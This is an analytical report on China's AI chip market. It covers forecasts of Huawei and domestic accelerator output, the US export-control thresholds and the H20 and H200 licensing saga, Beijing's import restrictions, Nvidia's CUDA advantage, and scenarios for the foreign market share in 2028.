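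Smuggled HBM could also raise Chinese chip output, but probably not enough to bring it close to Nvidia's. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's 2028 output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's if Huawei had ten times as much smuggled HBM as domestic HBM. That much memory would cost over $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte, and Epoch AI considers the quantity implausible.

In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Chinese companies start 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, which is 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, or 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Some analysts expect China to reach only 1.4 million DRAM wafers a month by 2030. The calculation also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, whose specifications Epoch AI had to guess.

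### Will China's shortage end?

Bernstein is much more optimistic. It thought supply in China could meet demand as early as 2027, with domestic chips making up 55% of the market. According to Aigazine, Bernstein expects domestic supply to grow from $16 billion in 2025 to $39 billion in 2027 and $91 billion in 2028, when it expects demand to be $88 billion. Forkast also reports that Bernstein expects domestic capacity to exceed demand in 2028.

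The 2027 forecast assumes that foreign vendors can still supply the other 45% of the market, worth about $30 billion. The 2028 forecast requires domestic supply to more than double in a year, to $91 billion, or about 4.5 million accelerators at $20,000 each. In Epoch AI's model, Chinese HBM would be enough that year for about 1 million of Huawei's Ascend 960DTs and perhaps 500,000 chips from other vendors. Bernstein's 2028 forecast therefore requires much more HBM, many chips without HBM, or much higher prices.

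The investment bank Goldman Sachs expects a slower recovery, with the shortfall in wafers made on 7-nanometre and better processes shrinking from 92% of demand in 2025 to 34% in 2035, according to Caixin's *China’s Advanced Chip Supply to Surge 46% Annually Through 2035, Goldman Says* (2026). Observatorio Global UDLAP's *China’s advanced chip supply to surge by 2035 despite equipment bottlenecks* reports that the bank expects domestic supply to grow 46% a year and demand 17%. If demand grew 40% a year instead, the shortfall would still be about 88% in 2035.

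McGuire argued in December 2025 that the gap with Nvidia is widening. He opposes President Trump's decision that month to allow H200 sales. His analysis starts from assumed numbers of chips and does not model the supply of wafers or memory.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
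| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

McGuire's median case was too low for 2025, when IDC counted 812,000 Huawei cards. Epoch AI's forecast of 1.5 million for 2026 is halfway between his two cases. But Epoch AI also expects fewer Nvidia chips than McGuire does, and its estimate of the share is almost the same as his, at just under 4%.

McGuire's figure for 2027 may be too low because he assumed that Huawei would make only 950s that year, but the 960DT is now due early in 2027. If half of the 4 million chips were 960s with twice the computing power of a 950, Huawei's share would be about 3%, still lower than in 2026.

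McGuire also says that China's supply grows linearly while its demand grows exponentially. In his high case, the number of chips at least doubles each year, but their total computing power rises by a similar amount each year, from about 0.6 million H100-equivalents to 1.3 million and then 2 million, because each 950 counts as fewer H100-equivalents than a 910C. For demand, he cites the computing power used for a leading training run, which has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. That growth rate describes the largest projects, and a country's total purchases can grow much more slowly. McGuire also cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that spending by China's big cloud companies will stay largely flat to 2027, which he attributes mainly to the lack of chips.

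Bernstein compares domestic supply with what Chinese customers will pay for, while McGuire compares it with Nvidia's worldwide output and the needs of frontier AI developers. Domestic vendors could therefore satisfy most paying customers in China while Huawei falls further behind Nvidia. But Bernstein's 2028 date also requires Chinese memory makers to expand much faster than Epoch AI expects, or vendors to sell far more chips without HBM.

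## Which foreign chips may be sold in China, and what was sold

US export rules keep Nvidia's newest data-centre chips out of China, but in 2026 the Chinese government restricted the older H200 more tightly than the US did. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November because the Chinese government would not approve large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

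### How the American test works

The US Commerce Department's export-control office classifies accelerators by total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can do per second, in trillions. The 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately, as data sheets usually do, so TPP is simply the rated speed times the length of the numbers in bits. The H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 15,832. Its 16-bit speed gives almost the same result, because the chip does half as many operations on numbers twice as long.

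Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimetres. For the H100 that is 15,832 / 814, or 19.4. *The Fab visualizations* explains that only dies with non-planar transistors count towards the area, which in practice means dies made on processes of about 16 nanometres and below. A vendor therefore can't lower a chip's density by adding cheap silicon from an old process.

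The bureau introduced the density test in October 2023. Its first rule, a year earlier, had restricted chips that exceeded both a performance threshold of 4,800 and a limit on the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China with slower links, such as the H800. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the 2023 rule dropped the link-speed limit that Nvidia had designed around. The bureau said in a statement quoted by Export Compliance Daily that chips below the old thresholds were still useful for training AI with military applications.

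The table below lists the thresholds for chips designed or marketed for data centres. The last three columns show the performance density that puts a chip in each category.

| TPP | Outside the rule | Middle category | Strict category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,600 | any | – | – |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | under 3.2 | 3.2 to 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | under 1.6 | 1.6 to 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
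| 4,800 or more | – | – | any |

An exporter needs a licence to send a chip in the strict category to China, and until January 2026 the bureau normally refused to grant one. For a chip in the middle category, the exporter can notify the bureau and ship without a licence if the bureau does not object. The rule does not cover chips meant for other uses, such as games or workstations, if their TPP is under 4,800.

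### Why a large, slow die can pass

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just inside these limits. Its 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second give a TPP of 2,368, 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold. It has the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H100 with much of its arithmetic hardware disabled, so its density is 2.9, below the limit of 3.2.

A chip with the same speed but a smaller die would fail the export test. The table compares the two Nvidia chips with three hypothetical ones and with Huawei's Ascend 950. An American vendor would need a licence to export a chip with the Ascend 950's specifications to China.

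| Chip | TPP | Logic area (mm²) | Performance density | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | strict |
| A quarter of an H100 | 3,958 | 204 | 19.4 | strict |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | outside |
| H20's speed on a smaller die | 2,368 | 600 | 3.9 | middle |
| Slow chip with four large dies | 4,700 | 3,000 | 1.57 | outside |
| Ascend 950 | 8,000 | about 800 | about 10 | strict |

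The density test treats the smaller of two equally fast chips as the more dangerous one because small chips could be combined to get around a limit on total performance. If the bureau had limited only total performance, Nvidia could have divided the H100's circuits among four chips, each with a TPP under 4,800, and the buyer could have linked them up again. The density test restricts those smaller chips too. To match one H100's arithmetic performance, a buyer needs almost seven H20s, with about 5,400 square millimetres of logic in total, and has to pay for the memory, packaging and servers that go with them.

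A vendor can't get around the rule just by adding silicon, however. A data-centre chip needs more than 500 square millimetres of logic to reach a TPP of 1,600 without entering one of the restricted categories, and 750 to come close to 2,400. More area then doesn't raise the permitted TPP until the chip has 1,500 square millimetres, which takes at least two dies. From there the permitted TPP rises again until it reaches 4,800 at 3,000 square millimetres, where the total-performance threshold prevents any further increase, whatever the area. A chip of that size would have 3.7 times the logic area of an H100 and 30% of the H100's performance.

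The thresholds have stayed the same since 2023 while Chinese chips have improved. The H20 has 30% of the Ascend 950's arithmetic performance, and even the largest chip the thresholds allow would have about 60%. In its replies to public comments, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) accepted that its restrictions might give Chinese suppliers a chance to fill gaps in the market.

The same thresholds restrict which chips foreign foundries can make for Chinese designers. Under the 2025 text, a foundry must presume that a logic chip made on a 16-nanometre or newer process belongs in the strict category and is meant for a data centre. One way to overcome the presumption is to show that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors, if the foundry or an approved company does the packaging. At the rated density of TSMC's N3P process, 30 billion transistors take up 134 square millimetres,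 almost exactly the size of the Kirin 9020 phone chip. A Chinese company that is not under separate sanctions could therefore have a chip the size of a phone processor made this way, but not one as large as an accelerator.

### The H20, banned and allowed again

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, although the chip passed the published test. The requirement applied to chips with the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, which neither TPP nor performance density measures. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) describes it as an important bargaining chip in that spring's tariff dispute.

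Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025. It then wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. In July 2025 it announced that the American government had promised to grant licences after all, and in August officials said they expected 15% of the revenue in return.

By then Beijing had started to discourage purchases. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July over alleged security risks in the H20, and Bloomberg reported in August that officials were urging companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. Although Washington had again allowed H20 sales, Nvidia sold only about $50 million of the chips in the quarter to October 2025, roughly 1% of what it had sold in the spring quarter.

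That September, the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation card that Nvidia had cut down for China. According to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, the card also sold poorly because Chinese companies hoped that Washington would soon allow something better.

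In November 2025, Reuters reported that the Chinese government had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. This closed state-funded data centres to Nvidia, even for chips it was allowed to export. Private companies could still apply to import Nvidia's chips.

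### Washington's conditions for the H200

President Trump decided in December 2025 to allow H200 sales, and this became formal policy on 15 January 2026. The H200 still needs a licence because it has the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the strict threshold. Under the new policy, the bureau would consider each application on its merits instead of presuming that it should refuse.

This policy covers chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The H200 is well within both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800. The limits seem to have been set to fit AMD's MI325X, the other chip the rule names, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000. Nvidia's B300 exceeds both, with a TPP of at least 40,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000.

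The applicant also has to meet many conditions, including certifying that the exports won't delay any American customer's order or divert foundry capacity from chips for American users. The buyer must not use the chips for military purposes and must screen anyone who rents them. A cloud company that buys the chips needs the bureau's agreement before it passes on the weights of models trained on them to users the applicant has not disclosed.

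Total exports of a product to China may not exceed half of what the vendor has shipped for use in the United States. For Nvidia's H200, this ceiling should now rise only slowly, since American customers mostly buy newer chips.

An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and the testing must take place in the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to pass through the United States on their way to China. This also lets the US government collect its share. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes a 25% tariff on eligible chips brought into the United States before shipment to China. The tariff on $2.4 billion of sales would be about $600 million if customs valued the chips at their sale price.

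Chinese companies' data centres abroad do not benefit from the new policy. The bureau still refuses exports to them by default, so in principle ByteDance could get an H200 more easily in China than in Malaysia.

AMD has sold much less under licence. It reported about $390 million in China sales of the MI308, its counterpart to the H20, in the last quarter of 2025, and expected only about $100 million in the next quarter.

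### Beijing's limits on imports

By May 2026, the US government had approved H200 sales to about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, said in July that deliveries had begun but quantities were very limited, according to Caixin.

The delay came from Beijing. China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, has to approve each purchase, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. In August, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, a tenth of the 100,000 or so each could buy under American licences. Regulators wanted companies to keep most of the rest outside the mainland and directed them to Hong Kong.

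Hong Kong is a poor place to use 600,000 H200s. At 700 watts each, the chips would need 420 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. That is almost twice the power supplied to all the computing equipment at the large data centre in Inner Mongolia that is thought to run on Ascend 910Cs.

In July, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should favour Chinese chips for inference, according to a report in The Information cited by AsiaOne. Total approvals might amount to fewer than 200,000 chips. This policy steers inference work, where Chinese chips compete best, to Chinese vendors.

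The chips held in Hong Kong would have added the computing power of about 600,000 H100s to China's supply, more than two-thirds of the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

Prices on the mainland also suggest that buyers wanted Nvidia's chips. At the end of October, sellers in the unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is about $110,000 per chip, including its share of the server. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the US government does not allow in China, cost more than 20 million yuan. The unofficial market is small, though, so these prices may exaggerate what a large buyer would pay.

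### Workstation cards as a way in

Beijing has been more open to a weaker Nvidia product. In September 2026, China's industry ministry asked ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies how many RTX Pro 5500 cards they planned to buy, and signalled that it might allow the purchases, according to The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026).

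Nvidia makes the Pro 5500 for professional workstations, which probably explains why it can sell the card in China. Below a TPP of 4,800, the exemption depends on whether the vendor designed or marketed a chip for data centres. An exempt card can therefore have up to twice the H20's arithmetic performance. Stan reports that the three largest Chinese buyers plan to use the Pro 5500 mainly for inference.

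ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of these cards at about $11,400 each. Chinese orders total more than 6 million, but one of Stan's sources said that Nvidia could make no more than 3 million for the whole world in 2027. Nvidia told partners to expect perhaps 5% to 10% of what they had ordered. The Tom's Hardware headline *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* implies about 60,000 cards.

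These orders are a poor measure of demand, because a company that expects to receive a tenth of its order has good reason to ask for ten times what it needs. The orders are also not sales yet, because Nvidia planned to send only samples in December and begin commercial deliveries in the first quarter of 2027.

### November 2026

On Nvidia's 17 November earnings call, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October. The Hopper generation includes both the H20 and the H200. She also said that Nvidia was no longer shipping the licensed products to China and had left them out of its revenue forecast.

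Nvidia's licensed sales to China were small for the company but large for the Chinese market. They made up 2.2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. The earlier statement that they brought in less than 1% probably referred to a previous quarter. Huawei expects AI chip revenue of about $12 billion in 2026, or an average of $3 billion a quarter, so Nvidia's licensed sales were 80% of Huawei's quarterly average.

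If all the revenue came from H200s at about $25,000 each, Nvidia sold about 96,000. That is close to the total if ten approved buyers had each received 10,000, although press reports mention only "several" that did. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth $15 billion at the same price, so Nvidia can't have counted most of them as sales in that quarter.

Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. Beijing's refusal to approve large imports would be enough to explain stopping shipments to Hong Kong, but Nvidia's change of management may also have played a part. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for months for permission to sell the H200, had resigned the week before, and Caixin thought his successors were markedly more cautious about China. Nvidia's board also set up a committee that month to oversee national security and export controls.

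Washington announced new restrictions at almost the same time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around the export rules by renting computing power in other countries. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The bureau filed the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later.

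The rule requires a licence to supply restricted chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. American law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies across sites that work together as one system. The limit equals the combined TPP of about 760 H100 chips, enough to fine-tune or run a model but far too few to train a leading one.

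The bureau also extended its licence requirement for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. It narrowed the ways foundries can overcome the presumption that a chip is meant for a data centre, depending on where the chip's designer or its parent company is based.

Morrison Foerster lists no change that ends the case-by-case policy for the H200, so the rule alone does not explain Nvidia's halt. The rule directly affects the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies use abroad. Data centres that already served such customers above the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

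## How durable the foreign share is

Foreign vendors have lost share in China more slowly than the best-known forecasts predicted. American and Chinese restrictions explain most of the loss, and there is little sign that buyers have stopped wanting Nvidia's chips.

### Forecasts and results

In December 2025, Bernstein forecast that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market would fall to 8% in 2026, from 66% in 2024 and 54% in 2025. It forecast 2026 shares of about 50% for Huawei and about 12% for AMD (TMTPost, *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026*, 2025). By June 2026, ABC News reported, Bernstein had lowered its estimate of Nvidia's 2025 share to about 40%, roughly level with Huawei's, but still forecast 8% for 2026.

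In August, TrendForce expected Chinese chips to take 90% of the market, according to *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* in Tom's Hardware. Two months earlier, TrendForce had forecast 79% for AI servers. The figures below are foreign shares, and the one in italics is calculated.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein in December 2025, Nvidia only | 66% | 54% | 8% |
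| Bernstein in mid-2026, Nvidia only | 66% | 40% | 8% |
| TrendForce in June 2026, all foreign vendors | – | 34% | 21% |
| TrendForce in August 2026, all foreign vendors | – | – | *10%* |
| IDC's count of cards, Nvidia only | – | 55% | 34% (first half) |

By IDC's figures, the forecasts of an 8% share for Nvidia and a 90% share for Chinese vendors can no longer be met. IDC expects about 4.8 million cards to ship in 2026, and Nvidia had shipped 678,000 by June, so it would end the year with 14% even if it sold no more. If AMD shipped about 80,000 cards in the first half, Chinese vendors can't get more than 84%.

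Bernstein's forecast for Nvidia is much more accurate if it covers only the sales that Nvidia reports. Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026. If that is half the market, as Bernstein predicted, the whole market is worth $24 billion and Nvidia's predicted 8% share is $1.9 billion. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October, which is 10% of that $24 billion. The 12% forecast for AMD looks much too high, since it would mean $2.9 billion a year and AMD expected only about $100 million of China sales in the first quarter.

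TrendForce's forecast has a similar problem. TrendForce also expected shipments of Chinese high-end chips to grow by more than 83% in 2026. Growth of 83% from IDC's 1.65 million Chinese cards would give 3 million, or 63% of IDC's expected total. The gap between 63% and 90% is likely due to TrendForce leaving out Nvidia cards that arrive unofficially. Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia officially shipped no new accelerators to China in the first half of the year, although some still got in. A narrower definition of "high-end" can't explain the gap, because most of the cheap cards it excludes are probably Chinese.

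Forecasters were right that Nvidia's share would fall. By IDC's count, it went from 62% in the first half of 2025 to about 47% in the second half and 34% in the first half of 2026. Two more falls of that size would bring it below 8% in the first half of 2027, so Bernstein's forecast may just have been early. But three half-years are little evidence of a trend, and a single decision in Washington or Beijing could end it.

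### Supply, policy and preference

IDC blames both growing competition from Chinese vendors and American controls on Nvidia's supply, according to 凤凰网's account of its report. The controls came first, keeping the newest chips out of China and, in April 2025, stopping the H20 too.

Since January 2026, Chinese policy has mattered more than American policy for the H200. Beijing held up 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. Adding them to the cards IDC counted in the first half of 2026 would have raised Nvidia's market share from 34% to 49%. The share would have risen further because some of these H200s would have replaced Chinese cards.

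Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). That policy makes sense only if companies would otherwise buy a lot from Nvidia.

Purchases are harder to interpret, because buyers have seldom had a free choice. In 2024 they could legally buy both Nvidia and Huawei chips. Blablová and Rahman report that about a million Nvidia GPUs reached China legally that year, mostly cut-down models, while Huawei made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs. These totals are weak evidence of what buyers preferred, because Huawei may have sold every chip it could make. But one of the cut-down Nvidia models, the H20, has only 39% of the 910B's 16-bit speed and 2.5 times its memory bandwidth, so Chinese companies were willing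 to accept much slower arithmetic to get Nvidia's memory, its software or both.

In 2026, ByteDance and Tencent each took about 10,000 H200s when Beijing allowed it. Prices suggest that other buyers wanted them too. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* cites a university procurement result from October that lists two H200s at 437,350 yuan each, or about $65,000. An Ascend 950DT costs perhaps half as much. The H200 is twice as fast at 8-bit arithmetic, so the university paid about the same per unit of speed as it would have for the Ascend. But it paid almost 70% more per unit of memory bandwidth, which suggests that it valued Nvidia's software or couldn't get the Ascend, though two cards are a very small sample.

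Chinese buyers don't want every Nvidia product. The RTX Pro 6000D sold poorly, though partly because officials discouraged buying it.

The chips Chinese companies choose abroad are better evidence of what they prefer than the chips they choose in China, because Beijing's import approvals don't apply abroad. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the US bans from export to China. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, says the training may have happened in data centres outside China. But the companies' choice was still limited, because Huawei's cloud business only began offering Ascend 950 systems to overseas customers at the end of November 2026.

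The purchases suggest that companies strongly prefer Nvidia for training but have a much weaker preference for it in inference, which they had already begun to move to Ascends. Sales of Ascends in a closed market can't show that buyers prefer them because, as Huang told Dwarkesh Patel, people without a better choice take the only one they have.

### Why buyers might stay with Nvidia

Nvidia's main protection is CUDA, its software for programming GPUs. Developers usually describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls a small program, or kernel, for each operation. Standard kernels also exist for CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA, but developers have to rewrite any custom ones. They then have to tune those kernels for the memory of Huawei's Ascend chips, check that rounding differences do no harm, and keep the whole program running on thousands of chips.

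Huawei released CANN in 2019, twelve years after Nvidia released CUDA. Developers often complain of bugs, crashes and poor documentation, according to Blablová and Rahman, and Huawei has sent teams of engineers to help Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek move their training code. Huang says CUDA appeals to developers because, when a program fails, they can assume the fault is in their new code and not in the large body of software beneath it. He adds that programs written for CUDA may run on any of the several hundred million Nvidia GPUs already in use.

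Large buyers can spread the cost of moving their software over many chips. Suppose the move takes 500 engineers two years at $100,000 a year each, for a total of $100 million. DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, so the move would add $625 per chip, a small addition to the price. A company with 2,000 chips would pay $50,000 per chip, more than the chip itself costs.

Small developers therefore depend much more on CUDA than ByteDance or Alibaba do, unless someone else does the work and shares it. But small developers buy far fewer chips. Dwarkesh Patel made a similar point about Nvidia's American customers, saying that five cloud companies provide 60% of its revenue and have the resources to write their own kernels. Anthropic runs its models on Google's and Amazon's accelerators as well as Nvidia's. Huang answered that this takes a lot of work and that Nvidia's share was growing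 anyway.

Nvidia's position in China is strongest in training. Developers used Western hardware to train more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, according to Blablová and Rahman. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips was iFlytek's Spark 3.5, in January 2024. Huawei has trained models on its own Ascend chips, but the runs it had disclosed by mid-2025 used only several thousand of them.

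The best-known warning about training on Ascends is DeepSeek's failed attempt to train its R2 model on them. Social media rumours in 2025 had claimed that the company succeeded with Ascend 910Bs, but Blablová and Rahman could not confirm them. DeepSeek has some of China's best engineers for this kind of low-level work, so a less capable company would probably have struggled more. But this was one attempt on an older generation of chips, and the failure could have come from the hardware, the links between chips or the software.

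Li reported for DIGITIMES that by July 2026 domestic vendors had gained a lot of market share without displacing Nvidia for training. This is possible because inference uses a large and growing number of cards, while only a few companies train frontier models. It fits Blablová and Rahman's 2025 prediction that Chinese developers would keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

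Shortages help Nvidia too. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, told ABC News that demand for AI chips in China still exceeded supply. As long as Huawei lacks the memory to build more Ascend accelerators, sales of Nvidia's H200 don't necessarily reduce Ascend sales.

### Why they might leave for good

Much of CUDA's advantage comes from the many developers who use it, because they find bugs, write kernels and answer each other's questions. Huawei is gaining users quickly. By IDC's count, it shipped about 1.4 million accelerators in China from January 2025 to June 2026, almost half as many as Nvidia. In the first half of 2026 alone, it shipped 84% as many. The best results so far are in inference, such as Huawei's tests with DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax's with M4.

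Dwarkesh Patel doubted that selling chips to China would keep its developers on Nvidia's platform. He said Tesla and Apple had sold excellent cars and phones there for years, yet Chinese companies came to dominate both markets. "We are not a car," Huang replied. He argued that drivers can easily change brands, but computing platforms such as x86 and ARM, the instruction sets of most PC and phone processors, have lasted for decades because replacing them takes so much time and effort.

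Huang's answer works better for cars than for phones. The iPhone is a computing platform with its own apps and developers, yet Chinese brands still took most of their home market. His x86 example is also imperfect. Moving away from x86 means persuading the makers of many thousands of independent programs to rewrite them, whereas a few dozen Chinese companies probably do most of the country's large-scale AI work, and each has only a few models to move. The comparison fits universities and small firms better, because they depend on software that other people wrote.

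If Huang is right about how hard platforms are to replace, Nvidia should be more worried about a long absence from China. Developers who have spent years rewriting their software for CANN would face the same difficulty in switching back. Huang seemed to accept this when he told Dwarkesh Patel that export controls had forced Chinese AI developers to focus on domestic chips. He said it would be "a horrible outcome" for America if a DeepSeek model came out first on Huawei's chips, and that half the world's AI developers are in China.

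Buyers also have good reason to fear another interruption. Nvidia's main legal product for Chinese data centres became unavailable in April 2025 and again in November 2026. A company that puts the chance of losing its supplier at one in three each year should expect only about a 30% chance of three uninterrupted years. It can keep using the chips it has, but it can't count on adding more to a cluster or buying their successors. This risk makes it worth paying to move to CANN even if Nvidia's chips are better and currently on sale.

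Congress could add to the risk. ABC News reports that Senate bills would let lawmakers review licences for advanced chips and would require the Commerce Department to track where chips go. Nvidia's commitment is also uncertain because it halted shipments in November.

State policy also pushes buyers towards domestic chips. State-funded data centres have to use domestic accelerators, and provinces subsidise electricity for those that do. Tom's Hardware reports that the government has added domestic AI chips to its "secure and reliable" procurement list and drafted a $295 billion plan for a national network of AI data centres in which 80% of the chips would be domestic. The other 20% could mean that planners expect to still need foreign chips for some time.

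Companies can't easily avoid these rules, because Beijing has to approve each H200 purchase. But Beijing has treated training more leniently than inference, and it asked companies about their plans for Nvidia's workstation cards. Officials seem to want foreign chips where domestic ones are weakest, at least until the domestic chips improve.

### Chips rented abroad

Counts of shipments to China exclude the foreign chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which may be a very large amount. Technopolis News reports an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies that the November US rule against such rentals could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. That is 10% to 14% of the current annual rate, and at least three and a half times what Huawei expects to earn from AI chips in 2026.

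If half of the lower figure pays for servers and networks, the other $22 billion would buy 550,000 B300 accelerators at $40,000 each, equivalent to about 1.4 million H100s. Huawei's entire output for 2026 is expected to be equivalent to 880,000 H100s. However, Jefferies was estimating revenue at risk, which probably includes sales to data centres that also serve customers from other countries. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, expects orders for newer chips to make up for any loss.

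If the rule works, some of this demand should move back to China, where it would mostly benefit Huawei and its domestic rivals. Foreign data centres could also keep their Chinese customers by switching to other vendors' chips, which, according to Technopolis News, could further reduce Nvidia's share. Huawei can already offer them the Ascend 950, but it has too little memory to make enough chips even for its customers at home. Chinese developers who lose access to Nvidia chips abroad may therefore have to make do with less computing power for a while.

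### Three cases for 2028

The following calculation uses invented sales figures to show how different policies would affect foreign vendors. In all three cases, Chinese vendors ship 4 million cards within China in 2028. Huawei makes 1.75 million of them (1 million 960DTs and 750,000 960PRs), and each Huawei card matches one H100. The other 2.25 million cards average 0.37 H100-equivalents each, a little more than Cambricon's Siyuan 590. All 4 million cards together provide about 2.6 million H100-equivalents.

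This forecast is cautious about the number of chips compared with Morgan Stanley's, which expects 4.8 million domestic chips as early as 2027. The forecast is less cautious about computing power, because it assumes that Huawei gets enough ordinary memory for the 960PR as well as all the HBM that Epoch AI expects it to get.

| Case | Foreign cards | Foreign H100-equivalents | Share of units | Share of computing power |
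|---|---|---|---|---|
| No foreign sales | 0.3 million | 0.6 million | *7%* | *19%* |
| Older chips only | 1.3 million | 1.25 million | *25%* | *32%* |
| Open sales | 1 million | 8 million | *20%* | *75%* |

**No foreign sales.** If either government blocks all sales, foreign vendors will still have some share, because some cards will arrive through smugglers and other indirect routes. The table includes an assumed 300,000 of these cards a year, averaging two H100-equivalents each. The foreign share depends most on this number, which nobody knows well. Nvidia's 678,000 cards in the first half of 2026 arrived before the first H200 deliveries. If cards kept arriving at that rate through 2028, or 1.36 million a year, and each matched one H100, foreign vendors would have 25% of the units and 34% of the computing power.

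Rented chips could raise the foreign share more than smuggled ones. If Chinese companies could still use 1.4 million H100-equivalents abroad, foreign chips would provide about 43% of the computing power available to them instead of 19%.

In the older-chips-only scenario, Nvidia also sells 500,000 H200s and 500,000 workstation cards. Current US rules limit a workstation card to at most about 0.3 H100-equivalents, so these cards add much more to the unit count than to computing power. The foreign share of computing power depends most on the assumed number of H200s that Beijing lets in. It would be 22% with none and 40% with a million.

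By 2028, though, companies may not want a million H200s, because Huawei's 960DT should have better specifications. The H200 would then sell mainly to companies that needed CUDA or couldn't get enough Ascends. To keep attracting buyers, Nvidia would need permission to sell newer chips over time. Replacing the 500,000 H200s with the same number of B300s would raise the foreign share of computing power from 32% to 43%.

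**Open sales.** In the last case, both governments let Nvidia sell its best products. It sells a million chips at about $50,000 each, which matches Huang's $50 billion valuation of the market. Each chip has the computing power of eight H100s, slightly less than Rubin's rated speed would imply. Foreign vendors then have a smaller share of the units than in the case with older chips, but three-quarters of the computing power, so their unit share understates their position.

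The result depends mainly on how many of these chips Chinese companies would order from a supplier that either government could cut off again. If they ordered 250,000 instead of a million, the foreign share would be 6% of units but 43% of computing power. Domestic vendors' sales matter less. If buyers switched to Nvidia and domestic shipments fell by a quarter, the foreign share of computing power would rise from 75% to 80%.
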